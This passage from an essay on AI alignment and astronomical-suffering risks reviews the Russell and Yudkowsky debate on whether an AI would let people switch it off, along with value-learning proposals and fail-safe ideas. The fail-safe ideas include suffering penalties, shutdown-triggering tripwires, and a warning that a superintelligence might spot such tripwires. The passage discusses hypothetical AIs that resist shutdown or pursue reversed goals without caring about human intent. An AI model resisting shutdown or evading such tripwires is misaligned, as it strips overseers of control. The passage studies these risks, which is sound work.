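Russell answered in the same post that a method for learning values is real progress, much as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing each root. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method would almost certainly be much simpler than human preferences themselves, but said this doesn't make an AI with an incorrect method any easier to switch off. Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off. They therefore disagree about whether an AI that has learned everything it can will still have a reason to defer to people.

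In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious target called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would agree on "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". An AI with this goal wouldn't just copy people's present wishes, some of which are cruel. Tomasik points out that many religious believers have regarded eternal torture as just. The proposal relies on the hope that people would give up such views if they understood more, but nobody knows whether their extrapolated wishes would agree. On his 2017 page, Yudkowsky also warns against giving an early AI this kind of goal.

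In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley (2025) proposes that AIs study a better-defined target, the preferences that evolution gave humans as social animals. He thinks these preferences rank some outcomes clearly but leave others open, so many value functions are compatible with them. They do clearly rule out killing everyone, which he calls "almost as bad as possible".

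Read literally, that phrase implies that no outcome is much worse than extinction. If lasting torture scored only slightly lower, say −1, option A would score 9.45 under the full V and would be the right choice. Dearnaley also suggests treating survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a softer one. A constraint against extinction alone would also favour option A, which carries no risk of it. But he would take any irreversible choice that people might regret just as seriously, and that surely includes one that leads to lasting torture.

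Dearnaley answers the worry about near misses more directly in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*. He argues that a capable AI that starts close enough to human values will correct its remaining errors, as a ball released near the bottom of a bowl rolls to the centre. For this to happen, he says, the AI must be willing to change its goal, it must care about what people want when it does so, and its changes must on balance bring it closer to human values without at any point taking it too far from them to recover.

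If all three conditions hold, the AI in MisconfiguredMinds would probably listen when people told it that its creatures were miserable. SignFlip does not meet the second condition. Tomasik expects such an AI to eventually understand what people had intended, but doubts that it would care.

Researchers disagree about how wide the basin of attraction is, and nobody has measured it. In a discussion of *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, Dearnaley wrote that he had come to think alignment was much easier than he used to assume. A commenter asked whether a mistake bad enough to miss the basin might be normal for most human projects on the first try.

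Some other researchers have also become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. This is one expert's judgement about extinction, and it doesn't show whether the risk of a near miss has gone up or down, because an AI that has moved closer to human values could be on either side of the peak in Tomasik's curve.

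### The case for fail-safe measures

Gloor argues that some people should work on making failures less terrible while others try to make alignment succeed. A utopian outcome requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values, describe them correctly and avoid many technical errors. Avoiding the worst outcomes might require much less. He uses the term "fail-safe" for measures that limit suffering after control fails, and credits Tomasik with the central idea.

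One of his proposals is a backup goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety test. The backup would be simpler and less ambitious, so even if it worked perfectly it might achieve far less. Another is to test early AI systems on "dummy goals", which are interesting enough to measure progress but would do little harm if a system unexpectedly became very powerful. He admits it would be hard to get developers who aren't worried about safety to use either proposal.

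Tobias Baumann, who proposed surrogate goals, collects more ideas in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. Developers could add a strong "never cause suffering" term to an AI's goal, or train a separate network to recognise plans that would cause great suffering and shut the AI down. They could also set tripwires, such as a fake opportunity to gain power by extortion that switches the AI off if it tries to use it. He warns that many of these ideas may be infeasible, and that a superintelligent AI might recognise any tripwire people could design.

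A penalty for suffering is hard to combine with an unlimited goal. If an AI could gain a million points by completing its task, a penalty of 100 points for causing torture would hardly matter. Baumann notes that the penalty would have to be infinite to work reliably alongside goals with no upper limit, and that the idea is more promising if those goals are limited. For instance, if V can be at most 10 points higher than it is for extinction, a penalty of 100 points is enough to rule out option A.

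But such a term also puts a description of suffering into the goal, and a system with a reversed goal would pursue that suffering. The separate network is safer in this respect because an error that reversed it wouldn't start a search for the worst outcome. The same is true of the test for plans based on Dalrymple's features. The network is therefore the better choice for someone who worries mainly about sign flips, but someone more worried about careless gambles has more reason to want suffering in the goal itself.

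The case for making this work a priority also depends on how likely such outcomes are. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, judge the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale (an "s-risk") to be comparable to the risk of extinction in both severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* considers the worst of these outcomes much less likely than extinction. It bases its case more on how few people work on the problem and on the hope that avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than solving alignment. These are expert judgements from a small group of researchers who have influenced one another.

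The guide also says that alignment is not necessary to prevent such suffering, and not sufficient either, because people might give an aligned AI cruel or careless goals. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) makes this its main concern. It warns that aligning powerful AI with today's values could make the flaws in those values permanent, and calls on developers to assess how their systems affect suffering. On this view, even a perfect copy of V could be dangerous, because the people it came from may not care enough about others' suffering.
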